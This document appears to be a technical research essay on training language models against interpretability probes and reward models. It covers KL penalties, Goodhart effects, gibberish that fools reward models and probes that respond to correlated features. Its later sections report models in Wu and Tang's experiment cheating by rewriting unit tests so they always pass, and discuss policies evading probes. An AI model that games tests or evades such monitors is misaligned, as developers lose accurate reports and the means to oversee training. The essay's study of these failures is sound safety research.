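Here Rᵢ is the reward of output i, and the advantage replaces it in the update. If a group contains the moss and the oak once each, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the scale drifts to 1.075, the rewards become 0.9675 and 0.645, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. Adding 0.2 to both rewards would also leave the advantages unchanged, so a rise that all the outputs share has no effect on the update.

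Subtracting a constant from the scores doesn't change the average gradient, because the average of ∇log π is zero. Schulman and colleagues use this to reduce noise. Without the subtraction, a sample of the moss gives a gradient of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the choice, and a sample of the oak gives 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30. The average is 0.075, but both samples are far from it. After subtracting 0.75 from the scores, both samples give 0.075.

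The cancellation removes only the part of the score that the outputs share. If a change in the weights raises the scores of texts about moss but not those of texts about oaks, the gap between them widens, and the texts about moss get a larger advantage in groups that contain both.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when rewards barely vary across its outputs, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extended the result to training with a KL penalty. GRPO, however, magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. Two descriptions of oaks that score 0.900 and 0.901 still get advantages of −1 and +1. So once every output in a group contains a tree, GRPO keeps training the policy on whatever small differences in score remain,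 and these may have nothing to do with trees.

The division also favors rare exploits. Suppose one output in a group of eight exploits the readout and scores 0.9, while the other seven score 0.6. The exploit gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the others get about −0.38 each. These advantages would be the same if the exploit had scored only 0.61.

### Would training rotate the activations away from the probe?

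A common objection to training on probes is that a network can keep a concept but store it somewhere else. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular survey of interpretability methods, says that a network can trivially evade a probe by rotating or dispersing the concept, at least in the middle of training. This claim concerns probes that penalize a concept, but rotating or dispersing the concept can also raise a score.

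Suppose a network represents the oak description by two activations, h = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe reads only the first, so w = (1, 0) and the score is 0.6. Rotating the activations by about 53 degrees turns (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0), which raises the oak's score to 1. If the later layers are adjusted to undo the rotation, every output keeps the same probability. A commenter on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* describes how to do this throughout a language model. The model's layers read from and write to a shared list of activations, so one can multiply every matrix that reads from the list by some matrix, and every matrix that writes to it by that matrix's inverse.

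At the start, the pathwise gradient of the oak's score with respect to the rotation angle is 0.8 per radian, so gradient ascent on the score would immediately begin to rotate the activations. The score-function gradient with respect to the angle is zero whatever the reward, because it multiplies the reward by the derivative of log π, and the rotation doesn't change log π for any output.

All the outputs in a group come from the same weights and have the same rotation, so none of them can get a higher reward for a better one. A method that scored many slightly altered copies of the network and kept the best could find the rotation from scalar scores alone, but policy-gradient training doesn't work that way. With a fixed reader, such as the original Gemma model that Prasad and colleagues used for their probes, rotating the policy's activations would not affect the reward.

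The rotation argument is therefore right about a probe score that developers differentiate through, but mostly wrong about the same score used as a scalar reward. It isn't entirely wrong about the reward because the weights that determine what a model writes also determine its activations, so making some outputs more likely can change the scores of texts whose wording stays the same.

The example with two descriptions shows this. Suppose one weight v, starting at 0, controls both the choice and the scale, with a = v and c = 1 − 0.5v. The score-function gradient on v is 0.075, as before. With a step size of 0.1, v rises to 0.0075, the moss becomes slightly more likely, and the scale falls to 0.99625. The average score drops from 0.75 to about 0.748. The full gradient is 0.075 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.30 and would have lowered v. If instead c = 1 + 0.5v, the same reinforcement-learning step raises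 the scale. In both cases the readout drifts as a side effect, which can go in either direction. To measure such shifts, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* runs the same texts through a frozen copy of the starting model and the trained model.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* disputes the claim that scalar reward does not affect activations. It argues that activations are part of the policy and that the words a model has already written affect its later activations, so reward will strengthen any behaviour that earns more without being detected. A commenter responds that reward favours actions that keep the probe's score low but, for any given actions, does not favour activations that score lower.

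A policy can learn to influence its reader's activations by choosing different words. For example, it might open every description with a sentence about a forest and then describe a car park. The opening could change the activations on the later words enough to raise the tree score there. This is an output exploit, and keeping the reader fixed does not prevent it.

A model may also have suitable behaviour available before training starts. In a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes imagines a brain-like AI in which one part learns to predict the world and another assigns value to plans. The predictive part might already contain two plans to deceive, only one of which sets off a deception probe. A reward that falls whenever the probe fires would then give the undetected plan an advantage, even though learning to predict would neither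 create that plan nor push the system toward it.

### Where a long search ends

With a fixed reader and no KL penalty, the maximum average score is the same whatever method the training program uses to raise the score. In the example, the policy reaches that maximum by always writing about moss. Scalar reward greatly affects how long this takes.

In the example, each update with a step size of 1 raises a by 0.3p(1 − p). A policy that initially writes about moss 1% of the time takes about 360 updates to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 33,400. The step is small when p is small because a rare output contributes little to the average, so an exploit that starts 100 times rarer takes almost 100 times as many updates to reach 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation within groups would reduce the number of updates needed.

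Mathematicians have studied this pattern in simple policies that have a separate adjustable number for every choice and follow the exact gradient. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a proof that such policies eventually reach the best possible average reward. But *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) showed that this can take an impractically long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three choices. When the best choice started with a probability of 5% and the second best with 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved toward the second-best choice and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

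Language models lack this guarantee because they share weights between outputs and learn from samples. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which consistently choosing one task always earns full reward, while consistently choosing the opposite task earns a reward half the time. From a poor starting model, training can get stuck on the worse option. This could keep a policy from adopting an exploit, or keep it using one when an honest output would score higher.

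Tied scores are another exception. In a policy with a separate number for each output, the gradient on an output's number is π(y)(s(y) − J). If descriptions of oaks and of moss both score 0.9, but the policy starts by writing about oaks half the time and moss once in 10,000 times, the push toward oaks is 5,000 times as strong. Training can then reach the maximum score with hardly any moss. This matters in practice because a probe that gives probabilities can score many good and bad outputs very close to 1. When the exploit's score is clearly higher, starting with more oaks only delays the shift to the exploit.

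Image generators allow a more direct comparison with activation maximization, because developers can compute the same input gradient, that of a frozen network's score with respect to the picture, and backpropagate it to the generator's weights. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking in such training, where scores rise but the pictures don't improve, to reward gradients that are not robust. Its method reduces the problem by perturbing the pictures and the generator's weights to smooth the gradient. Olah and colleagues similarly shifted and rotated pictures during their searches.

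*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a wide range of rewards produced high-scoring pictures that were unrealistic and full of artifacts. The paper notes that earlier researchers had guessed that reinforcement learning is less prone to such hacking than methods with direct access to reward gradients.

When a policy's outputs are continuous, scalar scores can reveal the reward's slope. If outputs of 0.9 and 1.1 score 1.8 and 2.2, the slope between them is 2. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general result. When a policy adds random noise to an adjustable average output, and the reward is smooth, the score-function gradient equals on average the one obtained by differentiating the reward with respect to the output. A policy that chooses between whole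 words can't compare small changes in this way, but it can still find high-scoring nonsense. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed this using scalar scores alone.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in*, whose author has worked on such training, lists as an open question how much harder it is to break a probe with scalar reward alone, without gradients through the probe. One commenter expects scalar reward to be worse in one respect, because differentiating through a probe will most likely break only that probe, whereas a policy that learns to avoid one probe through its behaviour may avoid others too. A reply to that comment points out that a conventional reward model, a network trained to score text, is roughly a probe on the last layer, and that developers have used such models without anything very bad happening to interpretability.

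Leaving out the pathwise term removes the direct pressure toward drift in a moving reader. In the original example, where the choice and the scale have separate weights, c stays at 1 however long reinforcement learning runs, while the full gradient would keep raising it indefinitely. Scalar reward also slows the search for output exploits, but it does not by itself change where a long search ends. A policy trained for long enough can still come to prefer the moss if its starting model ever writes about it.

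## Which outputs a trained policy can reach

Unless researchers add a prior, as they did for pictures and prompts, nothing penalizes an input search for ending on a string that nobody would write. A policy, by contrast, starts as a model of natural text, so it hardly ever samples such strings, and developers often subtract a KL penalty from its reward as well. The starting model and the penalty restrain different outputs.

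### How strongly a penalty holds a policy back

Write π₀ for the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, training maximizes the average of s(y) minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help, which requires s(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every output. Rearranged, this gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^{s(y)/β}

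So any output the starting model might write is still possible under the penalty, which determines how much a higher score can multiply that output's original odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective makes no reference to the starting model, and then the only restraint left is what the policy happens to sample.

The tree-writing policy could start from a model that writes about moss once in 10,000 descriptions and about oaks otherwise. Moss descriptions score 0.9 and oak descriptions score 0.6, so training would multiply the odds of moss by e^{0.3/β}.

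| Penalty weight β | Factor on the odds of moss | Share of moss in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 3.9% |
| 0.03 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million | 99.7% |

The moss becomes the more likely output once β falls below 0.3 divided by ln 10,000, or about 0.033. If the moss were 100 times rarer, the threshold would drop only to about 0.022, because it depends on the logarithm of rarity. A penalty therefore protects only weakly against outputs that are merely uncommon, but much more strongly against garbled strings, which are rarer by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

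### The price of a garbled input

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the numbers needed for a calculation on a real case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso ran a faster variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient against Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model trained to score chatbot responses, and looked for 133-token inputs with the highest reward. The best one found scored 2.2377, while the average reward for text from the language model Llama 2 7B-chat was 0.3329.

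Llama gives the winning input a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 10⁵⁸². That is about 10 nats per token, close to the figure for the garbled prompt that did best in the search for "dog".

Suppose a policy behaves exactly like Llama 99% of the time and produces this input the other 1%. If α is the share of outputs given over to an input and q is the input's original probability, the KL divergence is approximately

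α ln(α/q) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

The average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. Kwa and colleagues report 0.0257, which is the result of adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them, so there is a sign error somewhere. If Llama's average was really −0.3329, their total is right and their formula is wrong. Either way, the policy gains almost no reward for over 13 nats of divergence.

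To see what else 13 nats could buy, compare best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. If u is the fraction of ordinary outputs that score below the one it keeps, the procedure makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to measure how much a policy has been optimized. Setting it equal to 13.35 gives n of about 1.7 million. If rewards follow a normal distribution, as Starling's rewards for Llama's text roughly do, the best of 1.7 million samples lies about five standard deviations above the average. For that sample to score only 0.019 above the average, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.004, so nearly every response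 would get about the same reward.

Nobody would draw 1.7 million samples per prompt in practice. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, so 1.7 million would take roughly 96,000. The comparison shows how far a policy must diverge from its starting point to reach this input. Reinforcement learning can easily produce 13 nats of divergence. Most of Coste and colleagues' runs stayed below 150 nats, though they measured divergence somewhat differently there. But the same divergence would raise reward far more if the policy moved toward other outputs.

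The conclusion holds only if the penalty is large enough. On Starling's scale, the formula for π* gives the garbled input a higher probability than an average response once β falls below 1.9/1,340, or about 0.0014. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a β of 0.0001, though on a different reward scale. With a penalty that weak, the need to sample the garbled input first keeps a policy from learning to produce it.

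### When extreme scores come cheap

Starling's best input had too modest a score to make up for its tiny probability. Kwa and colleagues asked when a high score would make up for a low probability. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward's error, and they look at how quickly large values of X become rare under the starting model.

An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that eᵗˣ P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Distributions whose tails fall like a power of x, such as x⁻³, are heavy-tailed. All other errors are light-tailed, including those with normal or exponential distributions.

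They first prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with any KL divergence, however small. To construct such a policy, they pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs has a reward of at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. The calculation below compares an error with tail x⁻³ to one with tail e⁻ˣ.

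| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | Gain and cost, tail x⁻³ | Gain and cost, tail e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 for 0.15 nats | 10 for 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 for 0.0003 nats | 10 for 10 nats |

With the exponential tail, aiming for more extreme outputs saves nothing. With the power-law tail it makes the same gain about 500 times cheaper.

A second theorem shows that if V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. So when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get enormous rewards but do no better on the true measure than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Such a policy would also be hard to notice. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same theorems, notes that it matches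 the starting model most of the time and only very occasionally does something with an extreme reward.

The theorems show that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues concede that training need not find one. They deliberately produced something similar by training a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. The reward passed a billion and the responses filled with "the", which clipping the reward would have prevented.

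Light tails give much better results under the extra assumption that V and X are independent. If both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a cruder kind of optimization, which keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. The average of V then ends up where it started if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing a measure helps or harms the goal.

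These theorems don't directly cover a concept such as "contains a tree", because it can't grow without limit, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose 10% of ordinary descriptions have a tree, and let V be 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If we keep only the descriptions whose reward exceeds t, the odds of a tree are the original odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t).

With a normal error of standard deviation 1, the share with trees is about 83% at a threshold of 4 and approaches 100% as the threshold rises. With the tail e⁻ˣ, the ratio is always e, so the share stays at 23% at every threshold. With the tail x⁻³, the share is 47% at a threshold of 2, falls to 21% at 4, and is back to about 10% at 100, so strict selection loses the gain from mild selection. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in most cases as they increased n in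 best-of-n sampling.

Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 texts from Llama and found that Starling's rewards for them were close to normally distributed. Rewards for random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The gradient-guided search found no extreme rewards, though a stronger search might have. A light-tailed reward suggests that its error is also light-tailed, but they did not measure the error directly.

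Developers who use a concept readout can largely settle this when they design the training. If the probe's score is a probability, no output can score above 1, and a rare output can't raise the average much. A policy whose descriptions normally score 0.6 raises its average by only 0.004 if it turns 1% of them into exploits that score 1. To reach an average of 0.9, it would have to change three quarters of them, and anyone who read a handful would notice. The forum post also suggests capping how many times more likely any output may become. With a cap of 100, a moss output that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 can't exceed 1%, whatever it scores.

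### Errors that depend on the output

The reassuring theorems assume that V and X are independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. Earlier experiments had found that true quality falls when a policy moves far enough from its starting model. Independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse.

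It isn't enough for the error to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A reward of 10 could come from an output that is truly ten standard deviations above average, or from an unremarkable one with a large error. The second is enormously more likely. Selecting for high reward therefore selects unremarkable outputs. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0. It should be 1, since an output with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error, but their point stands because V stops growing.)

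Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and worked out two cases. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average value of the goal among outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They show that the goal keeps rising if it varies more than the error does (a > b), because c can't be less than −√(ab), so a + c stays positive. Otherwise, the goal can fall. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the goal gets steadily worse as selection gets harder, even without heavy tails.

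In their other case, outputs with a low goal value tend to have large, heavy-tailed errors, and selection drives the goal value to its minimum. With one choice of their parameters, a goal value that normally averages 1 falls to about 0.14 at a threshold of 10 and to below 0.003 at a threshold of 20. Both cases are constructed, and neither shows how an actual probe's errors behave. But they show that a developer can't infer safety from a well-behaved histogram of scores without also knowing whether the outputs the probe overrates are the ones that lack the concept.

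### A policy that learned to write gibberish

All this concerns outputs the starting model might produce. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the search is no longer limited to natural text. They trained language models by reinforcement learning against two highly rated reward models, using only the reward models' scores. They removed the KL penalty and altered the policy's text before scoring so that ordinary writing reached the reward model as nonsense.

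They tried two versions of the alteration and compared the results with GPT-5's answers and with random tokens. These are the average rewards on 100 test prompts.

| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Trained policy, first version | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Trained policy, second version | +43.78 | +14.81 |

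The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, yet it scored all 800 gibberish responses from the second version above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens scored poorly, so training had to find particular gibberish that the model scores highly. Before training, the same policy averaged −18.15, worse than random tokens, and about 9 of its 800 responses scored above GPT-5's.

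Those nine matter because they gave training something to reinforce, and they occurred at a far higher rate than the few early successes from which Gemma began learning in Qu's experiment. A policy whose natural sentences were passed directly to the reward model would have had almost no chance of sampling anything like them.

Starting from natural text protects a readout more than the policy's lack of gradients does. Kwa and colleagues used gradients against the Starling reward model and found an input that scored only about 2 points above ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found text that scored more than twice as high as good answers without using gradients. The reward models, scales and amounts of computation all differ, so the two results don't show which method is stronger. But the second result shows that a policy given only scalar scores can find the kind of unnatural, high-scoring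 input that activation maximization finds, once it no longer starts from natural text.

Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty and the natural-text constraint together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The arithmetic above suggests that when the penalty is weak, the starting point mostly determines which outputs the policy reaches. Adv-RM, an earlier attack they describe, also suggests this. It too used reinforcement learning to train a policy to find a reward model's errors, but it let the policy write normally, and the errors the policy found were in readable text.

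A natural starting point keeps a policy away from gibberish, but not from readable errors like the moss example. This protection can also wear off, because each update changes the policy that produces the next samples. Prasad and colleagues' legibility rating guards against gibberish more directly, because it lowers the reward for such text even if the policy starts to sample it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent projects have dropped the penalty when fixed rules compute the reward, for example by checking a final answer in mathematics, because the penalty slows training and may not improve results. The paper warns that dropping it is riskier when the reward is itself a learned model. That warning applies to concept readouts, which are learned models.

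### What staying typical costs

In the exchange about faces, one side objected that staying near realistic images trades quality for typicality. The objection applies fully to a KL penalty, which depends only on an output's probability. It penalizes a brilliant description that the starting model would write once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries exactly as much as an equally rare garbled string.

If scores are normally distributed, the best policy within K nats of the starting model raises the average score by √(2K) standard deviations. A limit of 13.35 nats therefore allows a gain of about 5.2 standard deviations, and doubling that gain would take over 53 nats. Because the required divergence grows with the square of the gain, outputs well beyond what the starting model does quickly become hard to reach. The commenter who raised the objection thought this was fatal for an AI that makes plans, arguing that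 most good futures look strange to us now and that a planner held to typical plans couldn't reach them.

Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy training labels and a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop the policy from exploiting the reward, which noticeably lowered the quality of the final policy. When they trained five reward models and used a conservative combination of their scores, such as the lowest of the five, a weight of 0.01 was enough. So part of the loss in quality comes from relying on typicality to prevent exploitation that a better score could prevent.

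The other side in the exchange replied that one can retrain the model of what is typical on the system's own outputs, and it will then include new things. A close equivalent in reinforcement learning is to replace the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs the penalty comes to dominate and the updates shrink. Its method periodically resets the reference this way, and the policy continues to improve.

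Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* why a fixed reference can fail. The policy can get close to the highest possible reward only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty barely constrains how the policy changes along the way. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best output a probability of at least one in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training still drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover, at any penalty strength. Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at every stage, so the policy moves only a short way each time, keeps a non-negligible probability on the best output, and reaches it over many stages.

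So the reply works, at least in theory, and typicality need not limit how good a policy becomes. But "best" in this theory means highest-scoring. Each reset multiplies the odds by e^{s(y)/β} again, so n rounds with weight β produce the same policy as one round with weight β/n. In the example with β = 0.1, the share of moss is 0.2% after one round, 3.9% after two, 45% after three and 94% after four. Repeated resets can lead a policy to a brilliant and unusual description, but they will lead it to moss just as readily if the readout scores moss higher.

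Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than this arithmetic. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies trained with resets produced outputs that the reward model scored more accurately. They argue that reward errors often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the output loses most of the reward, and that resets steer training toward flatter regions. But the reward could also be wrong across a flat region. If every description of moss and paint scores about 0.9, resets have no sharp peak to steer training away from.

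The safer form of the reply is to retrain the score along with the model of what is typical. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round they collected judgments on the latest policy's outputs, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. Reward exploitation tended to shrink from round to round, especially when they kept the judgments from all earlier rounds. Some remained after the fourth round, though, and most methods gained little after the third.

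They also had to choose where each round's policy should start. Restarting from the original model was robust, but it limited how far the policy could go, which is the same limit the typicality objection describes. Continuing from the trained policy avoided that limit, but policies that had exploited an early reward model often failed to recover, even when trained against a better one.

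## Why a high score may be cheaper without the concept

Starting from natural text and using a KL penalty keep a policy's output readable, but readable text can score high for several reasons. Training tends to strengthen whichever high-scoring feature the policy can produce most easily. If the readout is a probe fitted to labels, that feature may not be the concept.

### What labels teach a probe

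One simple way to build a probe is to take the average activations of the positive examples, subtract the average of the negative ones, and use the difference d as the weights. Suppose a description's activations are

h = c·u + s·v

where c is how prominent the trees are, s is how ornate the prose is, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. If the descriptions labelled "tree" average 0.6 units more of c and 0.4 units more of s, then d = 0.6u + 0.4v, and any new description scores

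d·h = 0.6c + 0.4s

The network represents trees and ornate prose separately, but the probe's score rises with both because they occurred together in the labelled examples. Other fitting methods can do better if the examples include enough plain descriptions with trees and ornate ones without. If trees and ornate prose always occur together, no method can determine which of them the labels refer to. A unit that the network learned by predicting text need not have this error, because its training data contained much text with one and not the other. It can still have other errors, such as responding to green things in general.

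Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built a probe to detect shortcuts, meaning easy but illegitimate solutions. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences intended to differ only in this respect and computed a direction from the average differences in 60 of them. The direction ranked the other 20 pairs correctly. But in all three of the pairs they print, the shortcut sentence has "I can" where the honest one has "I should". If most of the pairs share this pattern, the direction partly measures the wording, and testing on the other 20 pairs couldn't reveal this. The direction did carry over to very different text. Given one answer that cheated on a programming problem and one that didn't, it scored the cheating answer higher 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did so 51% to 57% of the time, little better than chance.

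Developers can try to remove a correlate they know about. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, split the reward in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty into one term per concept:

log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(y) + constant

where cᵢ(y) is a classifier's score for concept i. The sum includes concepts that merely accompanied the intended ones in the training data, and training raises those too. If u is such a concept, developers can subtract a probe's score for it, so that the reward becomes r − λs_u. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the training data for 5% of prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence. Subtracting the trait's score substantially reduced it. They knew which trait to subtract, however, because they had planted it.

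Probes also arguably leave less room for error than large reward models. A reward model may have billions of adjustable weights, and fitting them to labels can create new features that exist only because they match quirks of those labels. A linear probe has perhaps a few thousand weights and can only combine features the network has already learned. If one of those features is close to the concept, a modest number of good labels may be enough to find it.

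A linear probe adds its parts together, so more of one can make up for a lack of another. With the score above, 1.5 extra units of ornate prose offset one missing unit of trees, even if no trees are left. A more complex model could learn to require both. Developers can get a similar effect by multiplying separate scores, as Prasad and colleagues did.

### The cheaper feature rises first

Suppose adding one unit of the concept moves the policy 5 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, and adding one unit of style moves it 0.5 nats. A policy moves 5 nats if it always writes something that the starting model writes about once in 150 tries, and 0.5 nats if it always writes something that the starting model writes 61% of the time.

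Each nat of divergence used on style adds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the score, while each nat used on the concept adds 0.6/5 = 0.12. A policy that maximizes its score for a given divergence therefore raises style first. What it does next depends on whether style has a limit.

| KL divergence | Style stops at one unit | Style has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1 style, 0 concept, score 0.4 | 1 style, 0 concept, score 0.4 |
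| 5.5 nats | 1 style, 1 concept, score 1.0 | 11 style, 0 concept, score 4.4 |
| 10.5 nats | 1 style, 2 concept, score 1.6 | 21 style, 0 concept, score 8.4 |

More optimization helps if style is capped at one unit, because everything beyond the first half nat raises the concept. Without a cap, the policy never raises the concept.

A KL penalty can make this worse. With penalty weight β, the policy gains from raising a feature only if the reward per nat of KL exceeds β. At β = 0.2, the policy raises style and leaves the concept alone, even if style has a limit. A strong penalty kept out the description of moss because moss was rare in the starting model's output, but it does little against an exploit that the starting model already writes often.

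Assuming that each unit of change requires a fixed number of nats is a simplification. If the number instead grows with the square of the change, so that c units of concept require 5c² nats and s units of style require 0.5s², the best policy raises both from the start, by 6.7 units of style for each unit of concept. With 5.5 nats, it gets 3 units of style and 0.45 of the concept. In this case the concept rises slowly, unless ornate prose displaces text about trees.

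When models are trained on mathematics problems, for example, the reward often has one part for a correct answer and another for the required format. The format is much easier to learn, and Ackermann and colleagues report that policies can focus on it too heavily. They also report that their gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, prevents this.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern with length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia language models of three sizes directly on human preferences between summaries, without a separate reward model, and checked how well a summary's length predicted how much training had changed its probability. Length predicted this change better in smaller models and in models held closer to their starting point. The earlier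 example gives a reason for the second result, since a policy that can move only a few nats from its starting point gains the most from features that raise the score a lot per nat.

Subtracting a correlate can work even when the correction is imperfect. Suppose developers subtract 0.4 times the score of a style probe that measures 0.9s + 0.1c. The remaining score is 0.56c + 0.04s, which rises by 0.112 per nat through the concept and 0.08 per nat through style, so the policy now raises the concept first. But if the original probe's score also increases with some other feature that is easy to raise, the policy can raise that feature instead of style. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length during training, quality still fell under heavy optimization, and the correction may have made this worse.

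### When the task pays for what the readout penalizes

Unlike an input search, which has one objective, a policy may have several, and they can conflict. For example, a model that writes programs might earn reward for passing tests and lose some when a probe detects cheating. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the policy gains by finding cheats that the probe misses, but it gains nothing by evading the probe if honest solutions are just as easy. Some researchers who train on model internals therefore argue that the danger is proportional to the strength of the competing reward, and that a probe only has to be harder to fool than the honest behaviour is to learn.

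Suppose a program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, and a probe catches 90% of cheats and cancels their 3 points. A cheat then earns 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.5 + 3p on average, so cheating scores higher whenever p is below 0.1. The probe is therefore good enough for easy problems but not for hard ones. If developers deduct one more point from every cheat they catch, the average for cheating falls to −0.1, which is less than an honest failure earns. In this example, the danger begins when the extra points an undetected cheat would earn over an honest attempt exceed the average penalty, rather than growing in proportion to those extra points.

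Wu and Tang's experiment used these rewards of 0.5 and 3. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems, and let them rewrite the tests but didn't prompt them to. In the first 10 or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They then turned to honest solutions, which rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

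With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. So the pull from correct solutions affects whether a policy cheats.

Wu and Tang then used the shortcut direction as a penalty. For each answer, they calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeded the average for its group of answers to the same problem, and they reduced the reward r if z was positive. (They describe reading the score at the prompt's last token, but that would give every answer to a problem the same score, so they presumably mean the end of the answer.) One version subtracted αz from the reward, and the other multiplied the reward by 1 − α/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The table gives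 the results for α = 2, along with those for a penalty based on another language model's judgment of whether an answer cheated. They measured cheating when the model could rewrite the tests and problem-solving when the tests were protected.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheats / solves | Llama-3.2-3B: cheats / solves |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% |
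| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| Tests protected during training, no penalty | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

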